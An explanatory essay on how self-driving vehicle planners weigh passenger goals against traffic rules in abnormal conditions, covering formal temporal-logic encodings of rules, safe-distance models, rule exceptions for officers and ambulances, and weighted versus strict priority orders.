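# How self-driving vehicles pursue goals under traffic rules when conditions are abnormal

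## What a self-driving system knows, aims at and must obey

A self-driving vehicle can drive itself, on at least some roads, while nobody on board watches the traffic. The hardware and software that do all of this driving are called the automated driving system (ADS). Several times a second, a component of the ADS called the planner works out where the vehicle will be over the next few seconds. It combines three inputs: what the sensors and map show of the surroundings, the destination, and the rules of the road. Its output is a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point.

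The three inputs rarely conflict on an ordinary street, but they do so more often in abnormal conditions. These are situations that are rare in driving data, or in which something suspends, overrides or contradicts the usual rules. Suppose a driverless taxi is approaching a junction at 50 km/h on a green light. A police officer stands in the junction with one hand raised towards the taxi, and the passenger wants to reach an address two streets further on. A human driver would stop without much thought, but a machine has to complete several separate steps to stop, and any of them can fail while the others work.

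### Who has to notice the officer

When nobody is at the wheel, the automated driving system (ADS) has to notice abnormal conditions itself. Supervised driver assistance leaves that duty with a person, even when the car does nearly everything. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as handling steering, braking, lane choice and junctions all the way to the destination, while the driver stays responsible and must be ready to take control at once.

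The usual classification of automation levels turns on this division of roles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the role that the design assigns to the person and to the system, whatever either of them actually does on the day. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. California follows the same line. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's regulations, reserves the term "automated driving system" for SAE Levels 3 to 5 and leaves out assistance that needs a person's constant control or active monitoring. (At Level 3 a person need not watch the road but must take over on request.)

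The distinction matters for evidence as well as for liability. If a supervised car fails to register the officer and its driver brakes, an outsider would see no failure. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) similarly argues that driving without a human exposes situations that a supervisor might resolve unconsciously. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so because it runs driverless taxis, but the reasoning seems right.

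### From sensors to brakes

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the classical stages of the driving task as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The taxi's decision passes through all five stages.

A self-driving system first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras detect the colour of the traffic light and the wording of signs. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures the shape and distance of nearby objects, and radar measures speeds and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. A detailed stored map shows where the lanes run and other features that the sensors then don't have to rediscover on every trip. Waymo treats its map as another input, a kind of memory, which frees the onboard computer to work on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The officer is also new, because he isn't on any map.

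Perception then turns the measurements into a list of objects, each with a position and a velocity, together with the state of the signals. Kapse points out that an object detector typically passes on only a bounding box and a class label. That is probably enough for a parked van, but a box labelled "pedestrian" omits the officer's uniform and raised hand, and the later stages cannot recover them. The taxi would still avoid hitting him, but it might drive past if he is standing a little to one side of its path.

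The system then predicts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, observe that many prediction models assume that other road users obey the law, and that models trained on recorded driving learn the same assumption because nearly all drivers in the recordings stop at red lights. In the taxi's junction the cross traffic faces a red light, so such a model will predict that it stays stopped. But the officer may have stopped the taxi to wave the cross traffic through. A system that misses the officer will therefore apply the wrong rule to itself and expect the wrong behaviour from other road users.

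Planning often happens on two levels, with one part selecting a manoeuvre ("go straight on", "stop at the line") and another computing exact trajectories for it. In its simplest form the choice is a minimisation. Each candidate trajectory τ gets a cost,

cost(τ) = a · delay(τ) + b · discomfort(τ) + c · rule-breaking(τ),

where a, b and c are weights that engineers set, and the planner takes the cheapest candidate that also meets certain hard limits, for example that the distance d to the vehicle ahead never falls below a minimum d_min. Three candidates are enough to show what the officer changes.

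| Candidate trajectory | Delay for the passenger | If only the light counts | If the officer's signal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 50 km/h through the junction | None | Lawful and cheapest | Forbidden |
| Slow down and creep through | Some | Lawful, costs time | Forbidden |
| Stop before the junction | Most | Lawful, but stops for no reason | Required |

A planner with information only about the light picks the first row, which is correct given its inputs. Manas and colleagues describe several points in planning where a rule can change the result. The rule can be a hard limit, which here would keep the taxi behind the stop line for as long as the signal lasts. A rule that may be overridden can instead be a penalty in the cost function. A rule can also remove manoeuvres from consideration before the planner generates any trajectory, as when a no-passing zone disables overtaking. Or a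 separate monitor can check the finished trajectory and reject it if it breaks a rule.

The last stage, control, converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle then starts again with fresh sensor data.

### Which parts are facts, which is the goal, and which are rules

It is a fact that the lamp is green, and a rule that a green lamp permits entry. Similarly, a camera can record the officer's raised hand, but the gesture's meaning comes from the law. The taxi's speed, its distance from the stop line and the positions of other cars are also facts.

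A self-driving system's goal is to reach an address supplied by a passenger or dispatcher. Choosing that address is not part of the driving task, which the California DMV defines as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, expressly excluding the choice of destinations and waypoints. The planner represents the goal as a number, the delay in seconds for each trajectory. That number does not reflect why a delay might be worth accepting, so the rules have to account for those reasons through limits or penalties.

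The law ranks a police officer's instructions above a traffic light. Under the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), on which many countries model their traffic codes, signs, lights and road markings override the general traffic regulations, lights override signs that regulate priority, and an authorised official's instructions override all of these. The United States is not a party to that convention, but California law has the same result. Section 21462 of its Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, requires drivers to obey a traffic signal "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer", with further exceptions for avoiding a collision and for other emergencies. Wilfully disobeying a uniformed officer's lawful signal is a separate offence under *Vehicle Code section 2800*, as published by Public.Law.

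Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, use almost the same scene, set in a construction zone, and give the order as human officer, then traffic signal, then map data. They say that the difficulty is one of decision and not of perception. That seems only half right. The ordering takes one line to write down, but it has no effect until the system has established that this person is an authorised official, that the gesture means stop, and that he means the taxi and not the van beside it. (The map sits in their list for a different reason from the other two. It issues no orders and can only be out of date.)

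The gesture also has conditions, and the taxi needs more facts to apply them. In the meaning that the United Nations convention recommends to national legislators, a raised arm requires everyone to stop except drivers who can no longer do so safely, and at an intersection it does not bind those already inside. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a vehicle braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs v²/2a, about 32 metres, to stop. Half a second of processing adds about 7 metres. If the taxi recognises the signal 60 metres out, it can stop gently. At 25 metres it would have to brake at more than 5 m/s², and whether that counts as stopping safely depends on the wet road and the lorry behind. Another gesture in the convention, a horizontally outstretched arm, stays in force after the official lowers the arm, so a system that uses only the current image would lose the instruction.

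### Rules in code and rules in a network

The five stages describe a modular system, in which separate programs pass results down a chain. Here an engineer can directly add the missing rule that if a recognised official signals stop, the system must treat the stop line as closed, whatever the colour of the light. Anyone can then read, test and correct the rule. The weakness of this design is that an error in one stage can carry through to later ones. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Misclassifying the officer as a "pedestrian" is the same kind of error.

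An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network that maps sensor data to a trajectory, or directly to steering and acceleration. It uses a learned planner, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, either by copying recorded human driving or by receiving rewards for the outcomes of its own driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's system, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with such a network. Training adjusts the whole network towards good driving, so the officer's posture can influence the trajectory even if nobody defined a category for it. However, the rule about officers isn't written anywhere in the code, so if the network drives past one, engineers can't correct the rule directly. They can instead change the training data or the rewards, or add a check on the network's output.

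Actual systems fit neither description exactly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because systems with that label still have considerable internal structure and differ from older ones mainly in that their parts are trained together towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixture of the two. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses both to predict other road users and generate trajectories. The system also represents objects and road layout explicitly, so that a separate onboard layer can validate each trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes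 Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, who explains the need for the fast component by saying that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car.

Waymo uses police hand signals as its example of what the slower model is for. The model supplies "hints" about meaning but doesn't control the car, because it is too slow and its spatial awareness is too weak. The validation layer checks proposed trajectories against physical limits and traffic law. Neither of the company's posts explains how the two work together at a junction like the taxi's. This matters because a check that uses the colour of the light but not the hint about the officer would approve the trajectory through the junction.

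### Three kinds of abnormal condition

In some abnormal conditions **a fact is missing or wrong**. The officer stands behind a delivery van, or low sun washes out the lamp. Yu and colleagues add errors that come from the models themselves, such as a language-based component that reports a traffic light on an open road or misses traffic cones that are there. The planner may then choose badly even if its reasoning is sound, but it can allow for uncertainty. If p is the probability that the figure ahead is an officer signalling stop, stopping is the better choice whenever p times the harm of ignoring him exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a needless stop. If ignoring him would be a hundred times worse, the taxi ought to stop whenever p is above one per cent. However, a needless stop in fast traffic can also cause a collision, so the ratio is not always that high.

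In other abnormal conditions, the system has every fact right but **the applicable rule changes**. For example, it sees both a green light and an officer directing traffic, but the usual rule for green no longer applies. A school bus that stops to unload can close a lane, and a row of cones can replace the painted markings. These changes tend to be local and brief, and often a person announces them, so no stored map will show them in time.

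Finally, **two rules, or a rule and the goal, can conflict**. Manas and colleagues give the example of a stalled vehicle that blocks a lane next to a solid line. The taxi must either wait behind it indefinitely or illegally cross the line. A rule conflicts with the goal if the officer has closed the street that contains the passenger's address, because every lawful trajectory then makes the trip longer or ends it somewhere else. To handle such cases, the system needs a priority order among rules and goals.

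It makes more sense to call the case of the officer and the green light a changed rule, because the law already settles which instruction governs. Yu and colleagues class it as a conflict, but it becomes one only in a system whose designers left out that precedence. A single event can also be all three, as when an officer half hidden by a van closes the street the passenger wants to take.

### Limits, stops and repairs

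Four terms describe what surrounds the planner when it reaches the edge of its competence.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as place, speed, weather and time of day, in which an ADS is designed to drive. Under the California DMV's wording, it can also depend on whether particular traffic or road features are present. A company could therefore in principle exclude junctions under police control, but the vehicle would still have to recognise the officer to detect that it had left its domain.

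A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that an ADS should bring the vehicle to when the trip cannot or should not continue. Pulling over at the kerb would usually qualify. Where the vehicle stops matters, because a taxi that halts in the middle of the junction obeys the officer but blocks the traffic he is directing.

*Remote assistance* means staff who answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path from afar, without steering it. The California DMV draft separates the remote assistant, who gives information or advice, from the remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time. An assistant could confirm that the figure in the camera image is an officer, provided that the taxi asks, and asks early enough. (The state approved its new regulations in April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize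 Trucks and Transit* (2026).)

A *recall* is a safety-defect filing with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For an ADS, the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where it drives, so the vehicles may not need to return to a workshop. If a whole fleet were found to ignore officers' stop signals when the light was green, the filing would state the defect and the company's remedy.

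## Writing traffic rules that a machine can check

To avoid breaking traffic rules, a planner needs a test that takes a trajectory and determines whether it breaks a rule. Traffic codes don't contain such tests because legislators wrote them for people, who already know what a lane is and can judge what counts as a sufficient distance. Engineers have had to supply the tests, often without writing them down as rules. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) complain that many traffic rules are implicit in scattered parts of a vehicle's software. They want developers to state the rules explicitly in one central place and enforce them with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking that a system meets an exactly stated requirement.

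### One rule, from statute to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) wrote machine-checkable traffic rules for German motorways. They drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the United Nations convention, court decisions and the advice of lawyers. They needed all four because the convention is less concrete than national law, and national law often becomes concrete only when a court applies it. Their safe-distance rule shows the whole procedure.

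They began by finding the legal source. Section 4(1) of the German regulation and Article 13(5) of the convention both cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. The German section also restricts when a driver may brake, so they turned it into two separate rules.

Next they restated the duty in more exact but still ordinary language, so that a lawyer could compare it with the law before anyone turned it into symbols. A vehicle must stay far enough back to avoid a collision even if one or several vehicles ahead suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves less than that distance, the follower has a fixed time to restore it.

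Then they broke the sentence into predicates, which are statements about the scene that are true or false at a given moment. Call the automated vehicle e and some other vehicle o. The rule needs four predicates:

- *in_same_lane(e, o)*: the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common.
- *in_front_of(e, o)*: e's front bumper is further back along the road than o's rear bumper.
- *cut_in(o, e)*: o straddles two lanes, overlaps e's lane and points towards it.
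- *keeps_safe_distance(e, o)*: the gap between the bumpers is larger than d_safe.

The last of these contains the physics. With speeds v_e and v_o, braking rates b_e and b_o, and a reaction time t_d,

d_safe = v_e · t_d + v_e² / (2 · b_e) − v_o² / (2 · b_o).

This is the distance that e covers before its brakes act, plus its own braking distance, minus the distance that o needs to stop.

The final step was to join the predicates in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and time. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, explain its main operators with driving examples. G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until", so that G(pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on pavement)) requires a car to slow down for anyone in the road until that person has left it. Metric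 temporal logic, the variety that Maierhofer and colleagues used, adds time limits such as "within five seconds". Their safe-distance rule is:

G( in_same_lane(e, o) ∧ in_front_of(e, o) ∧ ¬O[0, t_c]( cut_in(o, e) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, e)) ) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance(e, o) )

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". O means "at some moment during the last t_c seconds", and P means "at the moment before". The middle part of the formula identifies the start of a cut-in, when a vehicle is cutting in but was not doing so a moment before. The formula requires e to keep the safe distance whenever o is ahead of it in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds.

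*SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, uses a simpler form of this rule as its running example, in which a vehicle must always keep the safe distance from the one ahead. This version leaves out the part about cutting in, so a driver breaks the rule the instant somebody swerves into the gap.

### Measuring by how much a trajectory complies

Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over time, provides a number as well as a yes or no when a trajectory is checked against a rule. The number helps a planner choose between two trajectories, or improve one that narrowly fails, more than a yes or no alone. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, defines the logic's basic statements in the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for measurements such as speed and position. The value of f is the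 statement's robustness, the amount by which a trajectory satisfies or breaks it. For the safe-distance rule, f is the gap minus d_safe, in metres.

The operators combine these numbers. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "eventually" takes the largest value over a period. "Always" takes the smallest value over a period, so the robustness of a rule that must always hold is its value at the worst moment.

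Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 25 metres behind. The car ahead brakes gently for two seconds before the follower reacts. The calculation below uses the values that Maierhofer and colleagues chose: a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking rates of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead.

| Time | Own speed | Speed ahead | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
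| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 25.0 m | 11.1 m | +13.9 m |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 28 m/s | 24.0 m | 16.7 m | +7.3 m |
| 2 s | 30 m/s | 26 m/s | 21.0 m | 21.8 m | −0.8 m |
| 3 s | 26 m/s | 26 m/s | 19.0 m | 9.4 m | +9.6 m |

The robustness of this trajectory is −0.8 metres. The follower broke the rule even with 21 metres of clear road ahead, because it was closing in too fast for that gap. If it had braked at only 1 m/s² during the second before, the margin at two seconds would have been +2.9 metres. A planner can use robustness in this way to estimate how large a correction it needs.

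Robustness values can also show side effects that a pass-or-fail result would miss. *μDrive* (2024), which lets users adjust the behaviour of the open-source driving system Apollo, treats a robustness of zero or below as a violation. With these adjustments, Apollo yielded to vehicles that had right of way, and the robustness of the yielding rules rose considerably. In some scenarios, the robustness of a related rule fell slightly but stayed above zero, so the car obeyed that rule by a smaller margin.

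The method works less well for predicates such as *in_same_lane*, because the distance to the lane marking does not distinguish a car drifting towards the line from one driving parallel to it at the same distance. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) instead generates a finite set of future trajectories for the vehicles relevant to the rule and bases the robustness on the probability that the predicate will hold. The result then depends on the prediction model as well as on the measurements.

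### How often human drivers broke the rules

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from highD, a collection of drone footage of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 22.1% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | 5.1% |
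| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.8% |
| Don't impede the traffic flow | 0.2% |
| Don't stop; don't reverse or make a U-turn; form an emergency lane in a jam | 0% |
| At least one of the above | 63.4% |

The distance rule was lenient for vehicles travelling at the same speed. At 30 m/s it requires a gap of only about 11 metres, which the follower covers in under 0.4 seconds. The rule is much stricter when the follower is faster. A driver at 35 m/s approaching a lorry at 25 m/s needs 42 metres, so some of the vehicles that broke the rule were probably closing on slower traffic before they pulled out. A vehicle counted as non-compliant even if it broke the rule only for an instant.

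The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.3 per cent, barely more than the 63.4 per cent that broke any rule at all, so hardly any vehicle can have broken more than one. For the most part, different drivers tailgated and sped, perhaps because speeding requires an open road.

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that the zeros show only that the formulas raised no false alarms, because no vehicle in these recordings stopped, turned round or had to form an emergency lane. They left out a ninth rule, about vehicles joining from a slip road, because the recordings contained no slip roads. The study therefore tested the formulas for ordinary motorway driving quite well but hardly tested those for unusual situations.

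When nearly two thirds of drivers fail a test of lawfulness, either the drivers or the test could be at fault. Maierhofer and colleagues defend strictness, arguing that an automated vehicle reacts faster than a person and so can obey the rules exactly and still fit into the traffic flow. Manas and colleagues are less sure, and warn that overly strict vehicles may disrupt traffic or encourage aggressive drivers to exploit them. That risk seems real for following distance, since other drivers may cut into a large gap on a busy motorway.

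### The assumptions inside a safe distance

The best-known formal distance rule is based on the duty of care in tort law rather than on a traffic code. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns one interpretation of it into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The model is designed to ensure that a car never causes a collision, though it can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because others can drive into it.

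For two cars travelling in the same direction, the model assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as b_max. The rear car speeds up at a rate a throughout its response time t and only then brakes, at b_min or harder. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if that comes out negative, with v_r and v_f as the speeds of the rear and front cars. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car has its response time and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

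We can prove by induction that this prevents rear-end collisions. The rear car sets off only when its gap is safe. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop, by the definition of d. Each unsafe period therefore ends without contact, and the gap is safe again when the car drives on, so the same argument applies to the next unsafe period. The proof holds as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse.

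Take both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

On a slippery road both cars might manage only half that braking. With b_min = 2 and b_max = 4 the distance becomes

d = 10 + 0.25 + 110.3 − 50 = 70.5 metres.

The rule is the same in both cases, but an automated driving system that wrongly assumes full grip will keep 40.4 metres and calculate that it complies exactly. If the car ahead then brakes hard, the rear car will hit it at up to about 11 m/s (40 km/h). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the values to differ for wet roads, ice and snow, but the system can use the values for ice only once the ice has been detected.

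Even on a dry road, the choice of values matters more than the form of the rule. When a = 0, the formula is the same as the one Maierhofer and colleagues used. Yet at 20 m/s their values require only 7 metres, compared with 40 in the example above, mostly because Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the following car can brake almost as hard as the car ahead. Neither formula provides a basis for choosing between these assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. A higher b_max covers more cases, but if it rises without limit, every driver has to treat the car ahead as if it were already standing still, which requires 65 metres in the example. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

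Responsibility-Sensitive Safety permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, but *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related objection that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper also objects that the model consists of equations of motion, not logical statements, so nobody can derive what its obligations and permissions together imply. The paper offers a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, to fill that gap.

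### Vague words and local rules

Traffic codes and courts define some duties with words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate caution", and whoever formalises them has to pick a number. German law lets drivers pass a slow queue on its right if they go only slightly faster than the queue. Maierhofer and colleagues set "slightly" at 20 km/h. They define congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less, and abrupt braking as anything harder than 2 m/s². These choices are sensible, but another team could defend different ones.

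They justify choosing anyway by arguing that automated vehicles remove the need for vagueness. The law leaves courts room because they have to judge cases on thin evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records the scene around it and permits an exact check. This explains only part of the vagueness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that the meaning of "being careful" follows social norms, which shift over time and which courts clarify case by case. Vague terms also cover situations that no legislator foresaw. If people are wandering on the carriageway after a crash, no statute gives the right speed in km/h, and the only rule that fits is the duty to drive with appropriate caution. A fixed threshold is therefore most likely to be wrong in abnormal conditions.

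Developers can also base thresholds on how people drive. Manas and colleagues describe a monitoring system whose developers analysed hundreds of recorded lane changes to find how much sideways movement usually counts as interfering with another driver. Thresholds set this way match what other road users are used to. But common behaviour isn't always lawful, as the motorway recordings show, and in abnormal conditions there is little behaviour to measure.

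The background knowledge that a rule takes for granted is just as troublesome. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, collected twenty rules from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. One of them forbids drivers on a road with such a line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. To encode it, a programmer has to add that the road has at least two lanes, that the line separates opposing traffic, and that "using" the oncoming lane means entering it. The formula must also leave overtaking itself legal where a driver can do it without crossing the line. (A language model that the team led through these steps translated 75 per cent of the rules correctly.)

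Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) formalised German rules for dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They, too, call traffic rules fuzzy and open to interpretation. They point out that planners traditionally treat a red light or a speed limit as a geometric obstacle, a region of space and time that the car must not enter. This works for fixed restrictions but scales badly to rules about how several road users behave, which is one reason to use logic instead.

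Lawyers have to check the formalised rules, but few of them read temporal logic. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) propose a way to break down legal text and represent its requirements and their flow so that programmers and the general public can follow it. According to Manas and colleagues, they also allow a 5 per cent tolerance on speed limits, to match how the police enforce them. This tolerance is a defensible reading of practice, but it departs from the text of the law.

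All this work has to be redone wherever the law changes. A right turn on red is legal in most US states and illegal in some countries. Mehdipour and colleagues note that rules differ even between localities within one country. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development* argues for a national framework of regulation data, because developers want vehicles that work across the country. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that duties depend on the scenario as well as the jurisdiction, and uses language models to derive them. A shared database would keep a vehicle up to date only on the written rules.

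### Checking the rules themselves, and writing in the exceptions

A precise formula can still misstate the rule it is meant to express. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) regard ensuring that a digital rule matches the intent of the original as an unresolved problem, since natural language often contains hidden assumptions. They combine model checking with equivalence verification. Model checking explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a given formula. Equivalence verification tests whether two formulations of a rule always give the same verdict.

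Suppose the rules require a car to stay behind the stop line at a red light and also to make way for an ambulance. A model checker could search the combinations of light, car and ambulance and find the case where the light is red, the ambulance is directly behind the car, and the car can make way only by crossing the line. No action satisfies both rules in that case, and the developers would learn of the conflict before the car was on the road. But the search covers only what the model contains, so if nobody included ambulances, the rules will look consistent. The number of states also grows explosively as developers add more kinds of object and event, so a complete search soon becomes impractical.

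Manas and Paschke (2022), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, wrote an exception to the rule that a vehicle at an intersection must stop before the stop line when the light is red. They distinguish an exception, where a rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where someone breaks the rule. They added the exception with a logical "or", so a checker also accepts a trajectory that crosses the line on red as lawful if a priority vehicle is behind.

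Public datasets contain very few recordings of such events, so the researchers tested this by editing the vehicles' coordinates in existing scenarios by hand. For each exception, they compared one trajectory that used it with one that ignored it. In the ambulance case, the car that ignored the exception stayed behind the line, the ambulance ran into it, and the check correctly flagged a breach. The other exception required a car to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing even though the car's light was green. The checks worked on these examples, but a handful of scenarios edited to contain the exceptions can show only that the formulas behave as intended.

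One objection is that the list of exceptions never ends. Ambulances, police officers, broken signals, funeral processions and fallen trees each need their own clause. Manas and Paschke would reply that adding a clause to a formula is easy, while teaching a neural network a new exception takes long and costly retraining. That seems right, but it helps only with exceptions that someone has thought of. Their formula also omits, for brevity, the condition that the ambulance has its blue light or siren on, so an ambulance returning to the garage would trigger the exception too.

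Speed is another weakness. One rule check took about 2.7 seconds on average, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 38 metres. Manas and Paschke suggest running the check only when a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present. This saves computing time, but the system must then recognise the ambulance before it considers the exception. They assume that detection is correct but acknowledge that it may not be.

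They only judged finished trajectories, so they also didn't need to rank their rules, which a planner must do. Engineers call such a ranking a rulebook.

### What a proof covers

Once the rules are written as formulas, a mathematical proof can establish more than any amount of test driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the lengthwise part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, and proved that no collisions occur in the model. It then generated code from the model in a way that preserves the proof, and used monitors to measure how closely a simulation matched the model. The monitors are needed because the proof applies to a vehicle only if the vehicle moves as the model describes.

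Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) wrote in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that if a manufacturer can prove that its vehicle always satisfies the formalised rules, the vehicle cannot be held responsible in a collision. Althoff and colleagues still claim that compliance "can be fully controlled" unless other road users break the rules. Both claims depend on correct inputs and on a complete and correct set of formulas, which nobody has for even one country's traffic code.

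Wrong inputs are hard to notice because nearly all the rules have the form "if this is the situation, then do that", which is logically satisfied whenever the "if" part is false. If the sensors miss a stationary car ahead, the monitor has no record of a vehicle in front, so the safe-distance rule counts as satisfied until the collision.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from their planning proof. They propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object, so that it is missed only if both fail at once. This works well for a stationary car if the failures are independent, but heavy rain or fog can make both subsystems fail together. Redundancy helps less when every sensor detects the object but the system misinterprets it. The predicate *in_front_of* compares two positions, which lidar can measure to within centimetres. An exception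 to the green-light rule for police officers would need a predicate such as *officer_signals_stop*. This is just as easy to write into a formula, but no simple comparison of measurements can establish that it is true. If the system misjudges the officer's signal, a monitor with the same information will record the trip as lawful.

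## Ranking rules and goals when they conflict

Even when a planner's facts are correct and its rules are correctly written, every available trajectory may compromise a rule or a goal. Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a double-parked truck that fills its lane. A solid line separates the taxi from the oncoming lane, where a car is approaching. The taxi can wait for the truck to leave, a delay of 30 seconds, or it can let the oncoming car pass and then drive round the truck, a delay of 8 seconds that puts the taxi over the line for 12 metres.

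To choose between crossing a line and waiting, the planner has to compare metres over the line with seconds of delay. Engineers can give each a weight, rank one strictly above the other, or fix some priorities and leave the rest open.

### What a weight commits the planner to

Suppose the engineers set a penalty of 1.5 points for each metre over the line and 1 point for each second of delay. The penalty is then 30 points for waiting and 12 × 1.5 + 8 = 26 for crossing, so the taxi crosses. If the truck will leave after 20 seconds, the penalty for waiting is only 20 points and the taxi waits, which is roughly what a sensible driver would do.

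In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), Halder, Kiltz and colleagues call weighting the most common way to set priorities, partly because it fits easily into standard optimisation. But they also find that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. A penalty of 1.5 points per metre may be reasonable on a straight, empty street but far too low just before a blind bend.

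Raising the penalty delays the crossing but doesn't prevent it. At w points per metre, the taxi crosses once the wait exceeds 12w + 8 seconds, which is 128 seconds for w = 10 and about 20 minutes for w = 100. A large enough delay can outweigh any rule with a finite weight, including a safety rule. If the oncoming traffic never stops, the penalty for waiting will eventually exceed the penalty for pulling out in front of a car. Engineers can make collision avoidance a hard limit instead, but then they have to decide separately what the vehicle should do when it can't avoid every collision.

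A weighted sum can also exclude reasonable compromises. Suppose the taxi could wait for the truck to move forward a little and then squeeze past, with 7 metres over the line and a delay of 20 seconds. This is faster than waiting and breaks the rule less than crossing at once. But it scores better than waiting only if w is below 1.43, and better than crossing at once only if w is above 2.4, so no weight selects it. More generally, Halder and colleagues note that weighted sums can't reach the non-convex parts of the set of best compromises.

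### Strict orders and written exceptions

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, works like alphabetical order. The planner compares trajectories on the most important rule and moves to the next one only if they tie. Suppose the order is no collision, then the solid line, then progress. Both of the taxi's original options avoid a collision, but waiting doesn't break the line rule and the other option breaks it by 12 metres, so the taxi waits. The planner never compares the delays, so the taxi would wait all night if the truck stayed there.

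With progress above the line, the taxi crosses even to save one second. (Ranking progress that high could also send a vehicle past a stopped school bus.)

| Method | Truck leaves after 20 s | After 30 s | After an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1.5 per metre | Wait | Cross | Cross |
| Weights, 100 per metre | Wait | Wait | Cross |
| Strict order, line above progress | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Strict order, progress above line | Cross | Cross | Cross |
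| Line above progress, with a written exception | Cross | Cross | Cross |

The last row changes the rule but not the ranking. Manas and colleagues describe a base rule against crossing a solid line, with an exception that lets a driver cross with caution to get round a stalled vehicle. If the exception covers the truck, the 12 metres no longer count as a violation. Both options then tie on the line rule, and crossing ranks higher on progress, at 8 seconds against 30.

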